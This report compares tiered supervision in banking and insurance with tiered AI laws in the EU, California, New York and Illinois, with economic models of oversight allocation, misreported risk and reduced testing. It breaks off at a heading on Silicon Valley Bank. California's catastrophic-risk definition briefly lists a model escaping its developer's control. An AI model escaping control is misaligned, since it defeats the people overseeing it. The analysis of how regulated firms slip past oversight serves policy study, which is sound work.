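# Matching AI oversight to risk: what banking and insurance show about tiered supervision and how it fails

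## What tiered oversight is and which AI laws use it

Tiered oversight means that public authorities sort an industry's firms or products into classes, called tiers, and watch some tiers more closely than others. Everything in a tier faces the same obligations and the same level of oversight. Bank and insurance authorities have worked this way for decades. More recently, the European Union and several US states have written tiers into their laws on artificial intelligence. A system's tier under these laws depends on its use, the amount of computation used to train it, or its developer's revenue.

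Tiered oversight is based on proportionality, the principle that the burden of rules and supervision should match the risk a firm or system poses. Regulation means the written rules, such as a minimum amount of capital (the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses). In supervision, officials examine a particular firm's books, question its managers and order corrections. A firm with simple rules can be supervised closely, while one with elaborate rules may not be supervised at all.

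### The four choices

Anyone who designs tiers must decide what to measure, where to set the thresholds, who assigns each firm to a tier, and what a higher tier entails.

The tiering variable is the measure used to sort firms into tiers. For banks it is most often total assets, sometimes combined with a measure of complexity or foreign business. A good variable is easy to measure and tracks risk, but few variables do both well. In *Proportionality in Banking Supervision* (2023), the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, treats the sorting of banks as one of the most fundamental issues in designing proportionate supervision.

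Where regulators draw the lines between tiers depends partly on national preference, even when countries start from the same rules. The Basel standards, the international rulebook on bank capital and liquidity, bind "internationally active" banks, a phrase the committee that writes them has deliberately never defined. *Proportionality in financial regulation* (Fernando Restoy, 2019) reports that the United States at the time applied the Basel III capital and leverage requirements only to banks with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure, while the European Union applied them to nearly every bank. A bank with $100 billion in assets and little foreign business was therefore subject to the full standards in the European Union but not in the United States.

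A year earlier, Restoy, who chaired the BIS's Financial Stability Institute, had distinguished two kinds of tiering. Switzerland and Brazil sorted banks into a few categories, each with its own set of rules. The EU, and to some extent the United States, attached exceptions to individual obligations, so a bank might be exempt from a liquidity rule but still face the full reporting rule. Categories are simpler and more transparent, but exceptions fit each firm more closely. By 2019 Restoy was suggesting that authorities consider categories, and ideally use the same ones for rules, supervision and planning how to wind up a failed bank.

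A law can assign tiers by formula, placing every firm above a set number in a given tier. It can also let an authority place a named firm or model in a higher tier, which is called designation, or let the firm decide its own tier or supply the facts that decide it, which is called self-classification. Most regimes mix these methods, because even a formula uses figures that come from the firm.

Finally, oversight intensity is how much examination, testing, reporting and correction a firm or system receives. A higher tier may bring more rules, more frequent reports or more visits from examiners, and one can increase without the others.

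### Simpler rules and lighter supervision

Restoy (2018), in *Proportionality in banking regulation*, argues that proportionality means different things in regulation and in supervision, and that the two meanings should not be conflated. In regulation, proportionality reduces the costs that firms bear. Large banks need complex rules because their risks are complex, but the fixed cost of complying with those rules weighs more heavily on small banks, which often have simpler risks. The remedy is to simplify the rules for small banks, which in principle doesn't require making them less stringent.

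A US rule for small banks shows that a simpler requirement can also be stricter. The ordinary capital test divides a bank's capital by its risk-weighted assets, in which a safe loan counts for less than a risky one. The leverage ratio divides capital by unweighted assets, which avoids the laborious work of calculating the weights. A 2018 law let regulators excuse banks with under $10 billion in assets from the weighted test if they kept a high enough leverage ratio, which the regulators proposed to set at 9 per cent. For a bank with $1 billion in assets and an average risk weight of 60 per cent, a weighted minimum of 8 per cent requires $48 million of capital, while a leverage ratio of 9 per cent requires $90 million. Restoy judged that the 9 per cent requirement would, more likely than not, make banks hold more capital on average than the Basel III minimum.

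A leverage ratio treats a risky loan and a safe one alike, so a bank can move into riskier lending without raising its required capital. Restoy accepts that simplified rules can encourage risky behaviour for this reason, and thinks banks that get simpler rules should meet stricter requirements in return, such as the extra capital.

Proportionality in supervision is about how an authority uses its own limited resources. It sends its examiners where a failure is likely or would do the most damage. The version of the Basel Committee's core principles reproduced in Better Regulation's *Proportionality* (2024) directs more time and resources to "larger, more complex or riskier banks". Under these principles, supervisors judge the risks a bank runs, how well it manages them, and the risks it poses to others. Size is only part of that judgement, so a small bank in trouble should get more attention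 than its tier would suggest. Restoy says that proportionality in supervision "is not a choice", and cites a survey of 16 jurisdictions in which every authority practised it.

Reporting involves both kinds. Small banks save money by filing fewer reports, but supervisors also use those reports to notice when a small bank is changing. Restoy cites Ignazio Angeloni's warning that less frequent reporting may make emerging risks harder to monitor. One of the three conditions he later set for a sound regime follows from this warning. Supervisors must keep enough awareness and control of the risks in firms with simplified rules. The other two conditions are that simplification must leave the basic capital and liquidity safeguards intact and must not shelter small firms from competition.

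### The European Union

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages over several years. It sorts AI systems mainly by how they are used. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* shows the categories as a pyramid with four risk levels: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal.

The top tier consists of prohibited practices, including social scoring, inferring emotions in workplaces and schools (except for medical or safety purposes), and police use of live facial recognition in public spaces (with narrow exceptions). These bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, added bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December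 2026.

High-risk systems are the most heavily regulated class of permitted AI uses. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, for which EU product law already requires an outside safety assessment. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the act, which covers areas such as recruitment and lending. A provider may conclude that a listed system is not high-risk, but must document and register that conclusion. Providers of high-risk systems must run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use, test the system before release and meet standards for their data, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's consolidated text of the act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

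None of these high-risk duties applies to providers yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were late. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for products and their safety components. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The amended act also exempts most systems already on the market by the new dates unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A recruitment tool that reaches the market in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

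The next tier covers systems that carry only transparency duties. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect, and those who publish deepfakes must disclose them. Systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. A high-risk system can carry these duties in addition to the high-risk ones.

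The lowest tier covers everything else, such as spam filters and video games. It is almost unregulated, and the Council describes it as unregulated, but the act still requires providers and deployers of AI systems in general to support their staff's understanding of AI.

General-purpose models, the large models on which companies build many different products, have separate tiers because no single use defines them. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model has "systemic risk". Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents,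 and protect the model and its hardware against intrusion.

The act treats a model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. This standard changes as the most advanced models improve and is hard to apply, so the act presumes that a model meets it if its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds 10^25. Whether training compute is a good proxy for risk is an empirical question.

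The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. It may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model, even one below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The provider of a designated model can ask for reassessment after six months. The Commission must amend the compute threshold when technical developments make that necessary, and can do so without a new law.

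Restoy's distinction appears in the act's treatment of smaller companies, which get relief in form. They may file simplified technical documentation, and their quality management duties scale with their size, but they must still respect the "degree of rigour" needed for their high-risk systems to comply. The amended act also gives the Commission's AI Office supervisory powers over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and over systems inside very large online platforms. Its officials may enter premises, examine records, and order access to the systems. How often they use these powers, and on which companies, will depend on the office's staff and priorities, which no threshold sets.

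### California, New York and Illinois

The state laws cover far fewer companies and do not regulate ordinary uses of AI. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve one of a few kinds of conduct, such as the model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

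*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's archive of AI laws, contains the text of a law that classifies developers by training compute and revenue. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. This count includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

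Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, covering details such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, review it every year, and summarise their risk assessments in the transparency report. They must send the state regular summaries, by default every three months, of the risks from their internal use of frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a US law firm, notes that California's reports go on a public website, whereas similar disclosures under the EU act go to regulators.

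Most of this is proportionality in rules. Large developers write the frameworks they must follow, and the Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews reports. The act does not create a body of examiners to visit developers the way bank supervisors visit banks, and it gives no agency the power to designate a developer as large if it falls below the threshold. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

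New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois AI Safety Act (S.B. 315) follow the same pattern. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, groups the three state laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), the Illinois law builds on the other two and is the first to require third-party audits. KPMG also says that only a few companies may currently meet the revenue and compute thresholds. The audit requirement moves the Illinois law a step towards supervision, since someone other than the developer examines the developer's work. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, sees signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three laws. It also notes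 that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

| Regime | Tiering variable | Line | Who assigns the tier | Main duties in the upper tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI systems | Intended use | Banned practices; safety-related products and listed uses; transparency cases | Provider, subject to checks by authorities | Risk management, testing and data standards for high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) |
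| EU, general-purpose models | Capability, presumed from training compute | More than 10^25 operations | Provider notifies; Commission can designate | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| California | Training compute, then revenue | More than 10^26 operations; more than $500 million a year | Developer, from its own figures | Published risk framework, risk assessments, incident reports |
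| New York | Training compute and revenue | Thresholds that few companies meet | Developer, in the first instance | Safety framework, transparency, incident reports |
| Illinois | Training compute and revenue | Thresholds that few companies meet | Developer, in the first instance | As in New York, plus third-party audit |

### Below the line, and who draws it

How far such tiers can be trusted depends partly on what happens in the middle tier, where firms or systems are large or capable enough to do wide harm but are not subject to the strictest regime. Banking has long experience of this problem. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, was in the middle tier. Smaller firms can also do wide harm as a group. Restoy observed in 2018 that systemic crises had come from several small or medium-sized banks with similar business models failing together.

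The AI laws also create middle tiers. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations falls under the EU's systemic-risk presumption but outside SB 53. In California, a company that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and has $100 million in revenue must publish a transparency report but needs no risk framework, however capable the model is. California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but it conceded in the same findings that models from such companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that more legislation might then be needed.

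The EU act and California's law both give the companies they regulate a part in choosing their own tier. The EU act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, as stated in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents, so for most systems the tier depends on what the provider writes. The Commission can put a general-purpose model in the higher tier even if nobody has notified it, but it must first find out that the model exists and what it can do. In California, the developer counts its own computing operations. When the Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions, it must consider whether parties other than the developer could verify who is covered.

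## What economic theory says about setting tiers and trusting firms' reports

### Dividing oversight among firms

An authority that oversees many firms has limited staff and must decide how much attention to give each one. A simple model makes the trade-off explicit. Suppose that a firm has a probability p of failing in a given year if nobody oversees it, and that its failure would cost society L. The expected harm is then pL. Oversight reduces this harm, but with diminishing returns, since examiners usually find the most obvious problems first. With s units of oversight, the remaining expected harm is

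pL·e^(−ks)

where k measures how effective each unit is. If a unit is one examiner working for a year and k is 0.1, each additional examiner-year removes about a tenth of the harm that remains.

Each unit of oversight costs λ, so the total cost to society is the remaining harm plus λs. The authority should add oversight as long as the next unit prevents more harm than it costs. A little more oversight prevents harm at the rate k·pL·e^(−ks), and setting this rate equal to λ gives the best level:

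s = (1/k)·ln(k·pL/λ)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If pL is below λ/k, the formula gives a negative number because even the first unit costs more than it prevents, so the authority should leave the firm alone.

Because of the logarithm, oversight rises much more slowly than risk. Each doubling of pL adds the same amount of oversight, about seven examiner-years when k is 0.1. A firm with a thousand times the cut-off level of risk gets only about ten times as much oversight as a firm with twice the cut-off level.

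Substituting the best value of s into the expression for remaining harm gives λ/k, which does not depend on p or L. Every firm that the authority oversees therefore ends up with the same remaining harm, however risky it was to begin with. If more harm remained at one firm than at another, an examiner would prevent more harm at the first, so the authority should move staff there until the difference disappeared.

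The result changes if a firm understates its risk by a factor r and reports pL/r instead of pL. If the reported figure is above the cut-off, the authority chooses the oversight that would reduce the reported risk to λ/k. The true risk is r times as large, so the remaining harm is rλ/k. If the reported figure is below the cut-off, the firm gets no oversight and all of pL remains.

### A few large developers and many smaller ones

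To see what this means for the middle tier, suppose an AI industry has five large developers and 60 middle-tier ones, each with a 2 per cent chance of a serious failure in a given year. A failure would cost $50 billion at a large developer and $2.5 billion at a middle-tier one. An examiner-year costs $500,000 and k is 0.1, so λ/k is $5 million.

| | Large developers | Middle-tier developers |
|---|---|---|
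| Number of firms | 5 | 60 |
| Expected harm per firm without oversight | $1 billion | $50 million |
| Expected harm from the whole tier without oversight | $5 billion | $3 billion |
| Best oversight per firm | 53 examiner-years | 23 examiner-years |
| Remaining harm per firm | $5 million | $5 million |
| Remaining harm from the whole tier | $25 million | $300 million |

The middle tier starts with less total risk than the large developers but ends with 12 times as much, because it has 12 times as many firms. This happens even when the authority allocates its staff perfectly. If a law exempts the middle tier, $3 billion of expected harm remains there, 120 times as much as at the large developers. Extending oversight to the middle tier would take about 1,380 examiner-years, cost $690 million and prevent $2.7 billion of harm.

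Few authorities could hire that many examiners. If an authority has only the 265 examiner-years that the five large developers would ideally receive, and assigns them all to those developers, about $3.03 billion of harm remains in the industry. Moving 106 of them to the middle tier gives each developer there less than two examiner-years and lowers the remaining harm to about $2.72 billion. The reduction is modest because moving so few staff can't do much about a tier of 60 firms, which still accounts for over 90 per cent of the remaining harm.

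False reports also matter most near the cut-off. A large developer that reports a tenth of its true risk still gets 30 examiner-years of oversight, though $50 million of harm remains instead of $5 million. A middle-tier developer can avoid oversight entirely by understating its risk by slightly more than a factor of ten, whereas a large developer would have to understate its risk more than 200-fold.

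The model leaves out the fixed cost of inspecting a firm. The Productivity Commission's *Reducing the Regulatory Burden*, a study by an Australian government advisory body, notes that a regulator facing this cost may do well to inspect large firms disproportionately often, because each inspection covers more of the industry's output. Adding a fixed cost raises the model's cut-off. But in the example, overseeing one middle-tier developer saves society about $33 million a year after paying the examiners, so exempting that developer would make sense only if the fixed cost were higher than that.

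### Why laws use steps

The formula gives each firm its own level of oversight. Laws mostly put firms into a few classes instead, partly because firms need to know their duties in advance and partly because estimating p and L for every firm is expensive. Economists have focused on another reason, the fixed cost of compliance, which burdens small firms most. Bradford argues in *Does Size Matter*, an analysis of exemptions for small businesses, that the benefits of regulation, by contrast, generally grow in proportion to a firm's size.

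When part of a rule's cost is fixed and its benefits are proportional to a firm's size, the rule is worth applying only to firms above a certain size. Suppose a rule costs each firm $2 million a year plus 1 per cent of its revenue, and prevents harm worth 5 per cent of its revenue. The benefit to society exceeds the cost only for firms with more than $50 million in revenue.

*The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (Brock and Evans, 1985) formalized this intuition. In its model, firms differ in their access to a scarce resource such as managerial talent, and regulators tax harmful side effects. Collecting the tax imposes administrative costs on both the firm and the agency. When larger firms have lower compliance costs relative to their size, replacing uniform rules with tiered ones may, under certain circumstances, make some people better off and nobody worse off (a Pareto improvement).

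This result is narrower than it sounds. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, notes that the "regulations" in the model are taxes on output and that the government can observe each firm's type. A regulator that knew each firm's type could come close to ordering each one to behave efficiently. Kaplow instead studies an authority that sees only how much a firm produces and exempts every firm below a threshold. This is closer to how California sorts AI developers.

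This kind of threshold gives firms a reason to stay below it. In the example above, a firm that earns 10 per cent of its revenue before compliance costs makes $5 million a year at the $50 million threshold. Just above the threshold, it pays $2.5 million to comply and its profit falls by half. It needs about $78 million in revenue to make $5 million again. A firm that would otherwise grow to $60 million or $70 million therefore makes more profit by stopping at $50 million. Economists call this clustering just below a threshold "bunching" and have measured it among banks.

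Bunching can increase or reduce the harm to society, depending on how much regulation would lower the firm's rate of harm. Suppose the firm causes harm worth 8 per cent of its revenue when exempt and 3 per cent when regulated. If it stops at $50 million instead of growing to $70 million, it causes $4 million of harm instead of $2.1 million. But if the rule reduced the rate only to 7 per cent, the firm would cause $4.9 million of harm at the larger size, so staying small would reduce harm. Kaplow finds for this reason that the incentive to shrink below a threshold can be too weak as well as too strong. A developer that keeps a training run just below 10^26 operations escapes California's duties, but it also trains a smaller model, which may be less dangerous.

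Kaplow also shows that higher compliance costs need not justify a higher threshold. If a firm is indifferent between complying and shrinking below the threshold, a slight increase in the threshold leads it to shrink. The firm gains nothing, because the compliance costs it saves equal the profit it gives up, so the main effect on society is a change in the harm the firm causes. Companies often argue for an exemption by showing that compliance is expensive, but this leaves out the harm exempt firms would do.

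That harm can be large. Kaplow cites evidence that US air quality worsened partly because production shifted to small new plants that inspectors rarely visited. An exemption also attracts harmful activity to the exempt firms, because they can do it more cheaply. Fines and lawsuits, the usual substitutes for regulation, work badly against small firms, which may not be able to pay for the damage they do. For example, an AI developer with $100 million in revenue could not pay for a billion-dollar accident.

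Compliance may not always weigh most heavily on the smallest firms. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Public Interest Comment on Laws and Regulations That Raise Barriers to Competition* describes work by Trebbi and Zhang, who found that the share of US firms' labour costs spent on compliance rises with size up to about 500 employees, then falls. At that peak, the share is 40 to 50 per cent higher than at the smallest firms. This is probably partly because firms lose exemptions as they grow. If so, tiering has moved the heaviest relative burden from small firms to medium-sized ones.

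### Firms that fail together

The allocation model scores each firm separately and adds up the results. This works if the damage from one failure doesn't depend on how many other firms fail at the same time. In banking it does, because when many banks hold similar assets and all need cash, their sales push down prices and cause losses at banks that were still sound.

Brunnermeier, Crocket and colleagues (2009), in *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation*, imagine a banking system in which every bank holds an identical slice of the country's total portfolio. Each bank is well diversified and looks safe, but if one fails, the others probably will too. A bank that lends only to one kind of borrower in one region is risky in itself, but its failure is less likely to spread because it is unlike its competitors. Brunnermeier and colleagues would impose no extra rules on such a bank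 to protect the wider system.

The 60 middle-tier developers in the earlier example show how a firm-by-firm score misses this risk. Each has a 2 per cent chance of failing in a given year, so on average 1.2 fail each year. If their failures are independent, the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is less than one in a million. If they all share a flaw that makes them fail together or not at all, there is a 2 per cent chance that all 60 fail. Each developer's pL is $50 million in both cases, so the formula gives the same amount of oversight. But if joint failures compound one another, so that the damage grows with the square of the number of failures, the shared flaw makes the expected harm more than 27 times as large. Companies that build their products on the same AI model could face this risk, because a flaw in the model reaches all of them.

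Brunnermeier and colleagues propose sorting financial firms by how their troubles spread. "Individually systemic" firms are so large or interconnected that no government would let them fail. They need rules to keep each firm safe and further rules to protect the system as a whole. Firms that are "systemic as part of a herd", such as hedge funds with large debts, matter little individually but can do great damage when they move together, so they mainly need the system-wide rules. Large insurers and pension funds with little debt need only the firm-level rules, and very small firms need hardly any rules. Brunnermeier and colleagues would classify firms by what they do rather than by their legal form. AIG, though legally an insurer, belonged among the individually systemic firms because it sold credit default swaps, a kind of insurance against other borrowers' defaults, on a huge scale.

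The group could not agree on how closely to supervise individual firms in a herd. Some thought it was still supervisors' job to control each firm's risks. Others saw no theoretical reason to interfere with the risks of a firm whose own failure would do little damage, and wanted only simple limits on things like debt and growth. Under the second view, a middle tier would need few examiners but would still face some binding rules.

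Brunnermeier and colleagues suggest measuring how trouble spreads with CoVaR, an estimate of how bad losses in the rest of the system become when a particular firm is in difficulty. Such estimates look reassuring during a boom, when recent losses are small, so they would tie requirements to things that predict future trouble, including debt, reliance on short-term funding and rapid expansion. Most tiering variables in use, such as total assets or training compute, measure how big a firm or model is, but not how fast it is growing or how closely it resembles others.

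They also considered whether authorities should publish the list of systemic firms, and decided against it. Firms on a public list might expect a rescue and take more risk, and others might change their behaviour to get onto the list or stay off it. But keeping the list secret makes it harder for outsiders to check the authority's judgement.

### When an honest report pays

So far the authority has mostly known each firm's true risk. In practice, firms supply much of the information that decides their tier. Suppose that a lower tier would save a firm an amount c. If the firm makes a false report to get into that tier, the authority audits it with probability q and imposes a penalty F if it finds out. The firm expects to gain c and lose qF. A firm that cares only about money reports honestly if

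qF ≥ c

If the lower tier saves a firm $10 million and the authority audits one report in 20, the penalty for a false report must be at least $200 million. The penalty can be smaller if the authority audits more often. If audits detect only half of false reports, it must be at least $400 million.

A penalty deters a firm only up to the amount the firm can pay. If developers have only $50 million each, the authority must audit at least a fifth of them, even if its audits never miss anything. Smaller firms are therefore harder to deter, yet authorities usually inspect them least. The saving c also depends on how the tiers are designed, so if the top tier's requirements are much stricter than those of the tier below, the authority needs more audits or larger fines to keep reports honest. In the EU's AI Act, F corresponds to the fine for wrongly classifying a system as outside the high-risk tier.

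The inequality also assumes that the authority will keep auditing. If every firm reports honestly, audits find nothing and look like a waste of money, so the authority is tempted to stop. Once it stops, firms benefit from lying. *Regulatory Practices and the Impossibility to Extract Truthful Risk Information* analyses a regulator that insures a bank's deposits and can't commit itself in advance to audits and sanctions. In most cases, a high-risk bank sometimes misreports its risk even under the best available contract. A law that fixes a minimum number of random audits a year would reduce this temptation to stop auditing.

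### A floor that ignores the report

Basel II, the version of the Basel standards adopted before the financial crisis, let many banks calculate their capital requirements from their own estimates of risk. Blum (2008), in *Why 'Basel II' may need a leverage ratio restriction*, finds that a minimum leverage ratio, which does not depend on reported risk, may be necessary to make banks report truthfully when supervisors have only a limited ability to identify or punish those that understate their risk.

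An example shows why such a crude rule can improve the information supervisors get. Suppose a bank with $1 billion in assets must hold $40 million of capital if it is low-risk and $80 million if it is high-risk, and each dollar of capital costs its owners 10 cents a year. A high-risk bank that claims to be low-risk saves $4 million a year. The most the supervisor can take as a penalty is the bank's $40 million of capital, so it must catch at least one in ten false reports to deter lying. If every bank must hold at least $60 million, lying saves only $2 million a year and the supervisor can take up to $60 million, so it needs to catch only one in 30.

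The floor also changes the bank's incentive to take risks. Shareholders have limited liability, so they keep the profits from a gamble that succeeds but lose no more than their own stake if it fails. Depositors or the deposit insurer bear the rest of the loss. When shareholders have more of their own money in the bank, they bear more of the loss, so hiding a risky portfolio becomes less attractive.

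The drawback is that an honest low-risk bank must hold $60 million of capital when its risks justify only $40 million. In AI regulation, a comparable floor would be duties that every developer owes regardless of the tier it claims, such as reporting serious incidents. These duties would reduce the gain from claiming a lower tier. They would not give the developer more money to lose, the other half of Blum's argument, unless they included something like compulsory insurance or a deposit with the regulator.

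### Firms that choose their own risk models

A bank can understate its risk without telling an obvious lie, by choosing a statistical model that gives a low estimate. *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (Colliard, 2015) calls this a "hidden model" problem and distinguishes it from an honest modelling mistake. Outsiders can find it hard to tell the two apart. In August 2007, for example, Goldman Sachs suffered several losses in a row that, by its own models, should have happened once in 10^135 years.

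In Colliard's 2015 draft, a regulator can in principle keep banks from choosing optimistic models by penalising those whose losses are implausibly large given the model they reported. Bank rules have worked this way for trading risks since 1996. Banks report how much they could lose in a day, and those whose losses exceed that figure too often must hold more capital. A bank that chooses an optimistic model holds less capital now but can expect a penalty later.

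This fails when the models disagree mainly about rare disasters. An optimistic model and a cautious one may make the same predictions about ordinary years, so the regulator can't tell which is right until a disaster happens. By then, a bank that used the optimistic model to justify holding little capital is insolvent and cannot pay a penalty.

Colliard considers several remedies. The regulator could promise to rescue troubled banks that had reported cautious estimates and let the others fail, which would give every bank a reason to report cautiously. If rescues aren't feasible, it could set capital requirements so high that even a failing bank has something to lose, or reward banks for reporting high risks. Each option either costs taxpayers money or reduces lending.

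Colliard disagrees with Blum about the leverage floor. A floor restricts lending by safe banks because it exceeds their risk-based requirement. This reduces the supply of credit and raises interest rates on loans. Lending then becomes more profitable for riskier banks, which the floor doesn't restrict, and more of them choose optimistic models so that they can lend more. Colliard traces the different conclusion to Blum's assumption that there are only two types of bank. Making capital requirements less sensitive to banks' reports is equivalent to a floor when there are two types, but is usually the better remedy when there are more.

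The published version of Colliard's article, *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (2019), emphasises audits, which a supervisor can use to discourage optimistic models. To save on audits, the supervisor makes capital requirements less sensitive to reported risk. If a supranational body has set stricter requirements than a national supervisor would like, the supervisor may prefer to tolerate biased models. The same could happen under the EU's AI Act where national authorities enforce common European rules against companies that their own governments want to support.

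The allocation formula matches oversight to risk exactly, but only if firms report truthfully. When reports may be untruthful, the authority may do better with smaller differences between tiers than the formula sets, even though some safe firms then get too much oversight and some risky ones too little.

### When close monitoring reduces what firms know

*Regulating a Model* (Leitner and Yilmaz, 2016), a working paper published in a journal in 2019, shows that responding to these problems with more monitoring can backfire, even if the monitoring is free. In its model, a regulator decides whether to let a bank make a risky investment and relies on information that the bank produces. The bank can create several models and show the regulator only some of them. The more closely the regulator monitors the bank, the more likely it is to find the others.

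In their example, a bank owes $1 and can put $1 into a project that pays either $2 or nothing. There are four equally likely states of the world. The regulator wants the bank to invest only when the project is worth more than it costs. In state 2 the project is worth less than it costs, but the bank's owners still gain from investing because the lenders bear most of the loss if it fails.

| State | Chance of success | Net value to society | Gain to the bank's owners |
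|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −$0.80 | −$0.17 |
| 2 | 40% | −$0.20 | $0.22 |
| 3 | 40% | −$0.20 | −$0.08 |
| 4 | 80% | $0.60 | $0.60 |

The bank can build a detailed model that identifies the exact state, or a crude one that shows only whether the state is 1 or something better. If the regulator sees everything, it allows the project only in state 4 when the model is detailed, and the owners expect to gain 15 cents. When the model is crude, the regulator allows the project in states 2, 3 and 4, because the project is worthwhile on average across them, and the owners expect to gain 18.5 cents. So the bank builds only the crude model, and it then invests in state 3, where even its owners lose.

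The regulator does better by promising not to look at the bank's detailed model. The bank then builds both models, shows the regulator only the crude one, and uses the detailed one to avoid investing in state 3. This raises society's expected gain from 5 cents to 10.

This result depends on how much the bank benefits from good information. If it owes only 80 cents, its owners bear more of the losses and want the detailed model even under full monitoring, so the regulator should monitor fully and society gains 15 cents. More generally, Leitner and Yilmaz find that full monitoring is best unless the bank's incentive to produce information is moderate. A bank with a very strong incentive investigates its risks anyway. If the incentive is very weak, the regulator could encourage the bank to investigate only by monitoring so little that the regulator itself would learn almost nothing.

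Leitner and Yilmaz note that the same reasoning applies to drug companies investigating side effects. AI developers that test for dangerous capabilities face a similar choice, since a worrying result could delay a release. If developers must report every test result to the regulator, they may run fewer tests. Heavy penalties for knowingly taking a bad risk can also discourage testing, because a firm that never investigated a risk can't have known about it. An authority can avoid some of this by requiring particular tests, though the regulator in Leitner and Yilmaz's theory has no power to do so. Independent information also helps. In their theory, a bank produces more information when the regulator has better models of its own, because the bank can no longer get permission to invest in the worst cases by staying ignorant.

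Evidence from banking suggests that these effects occur in practice. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022) finds that German banks systematically understated their risks, especially where they had more to gain. *Supranational supervision* finds that local supervisors in Europe had favoured larger banks. A new central supervisor ended this and made banks hold more capital against loans to the same firms, but the banks' risk models also lost information. The loss fits the prediction of Leitner and Yilmaz, although more standardised supervision could also have caused it without banks choosing to know less.

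### Estimating the risk of an AI model

All of this theory assumes that someone can estimate p and L. Bank supervisors can draw on a long record of banking crises, and Brunnermeier and colleagues reckoned that the 2007 crisis was closer to the hundredth than the first. Even so, Colliard describes models of ordinary loan losses as extremely difficult to test, because they usually forecast a year ahead and the data are scarce. No comparable record exists for catastrophic failures of AI models, and a new AI model may have abilities that no earlier one had.

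Errors in these estimates affect some developers more than others. In the earlier example, an estimate that is ten times too low cuts oversight of a large developer by 23 examiner-years, to 30. The same error removes all oversight of a middle-tier developer. An authority that can't tell whether a firm's expected harm is $5 million or $50 million can't tell which side of the cut-off the firm belongs on.

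Uncertainty is not a reason to assume the risk is low. Suppose the authority thinks a middle-tier developer's chance of failure is equally likely to be 0.2, 2 or 20 per cent. The average is 7.4 per cent, well above the middle guess, because the highest possibility contributes most of the expected harm. The best level of oversight rises from 23 to 36 examiner-years. Someone still has to choose the possibilities and their weights, and a developer and a regulator may choose very differently.

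The effectiveness of oversight, k, is also uncertain. The model assumes each examiner-year removes the same fraction of the remaining harm at every firm, but adding examiners won't help with a kind of flaw they don't know how to find. If k were half as large, both the cut-off and the remaining harm at each firm would double, and a large developer would need 92 examiner-years instead of 53. Better testing methods could therefore improve safety more than adding examiners who use poor methods.

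Penalties after the fact are weaker for AI than for trading losses. A bank's daily losses give supervisors frequent chances to check its estimates. A developer's claim that its model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe can look correct for years and still be wrong. This is a more severe form of Colliard's problem of rare disasters. If the catastrophe happens, the damage may exceed everything the developer owns. And if the developer has released the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies.

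These difficulties are a reason to set tiers by simple variables such as revenue and training compute, even though these are only loosely connected with risk. An auditor can check a developer's revenue against its accounts and its training compute against records of the hardware it used, so false reports of either are detectable and the condition qF ≥ c can hold. There are no such records for checking an estimate of p, so if a law assigned tiers directly by estimated risk, the authority would need its own tests before it could show that a developer's estimate was wrong.

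## Silicon Valley Bank: a fast-growing bank between tiers

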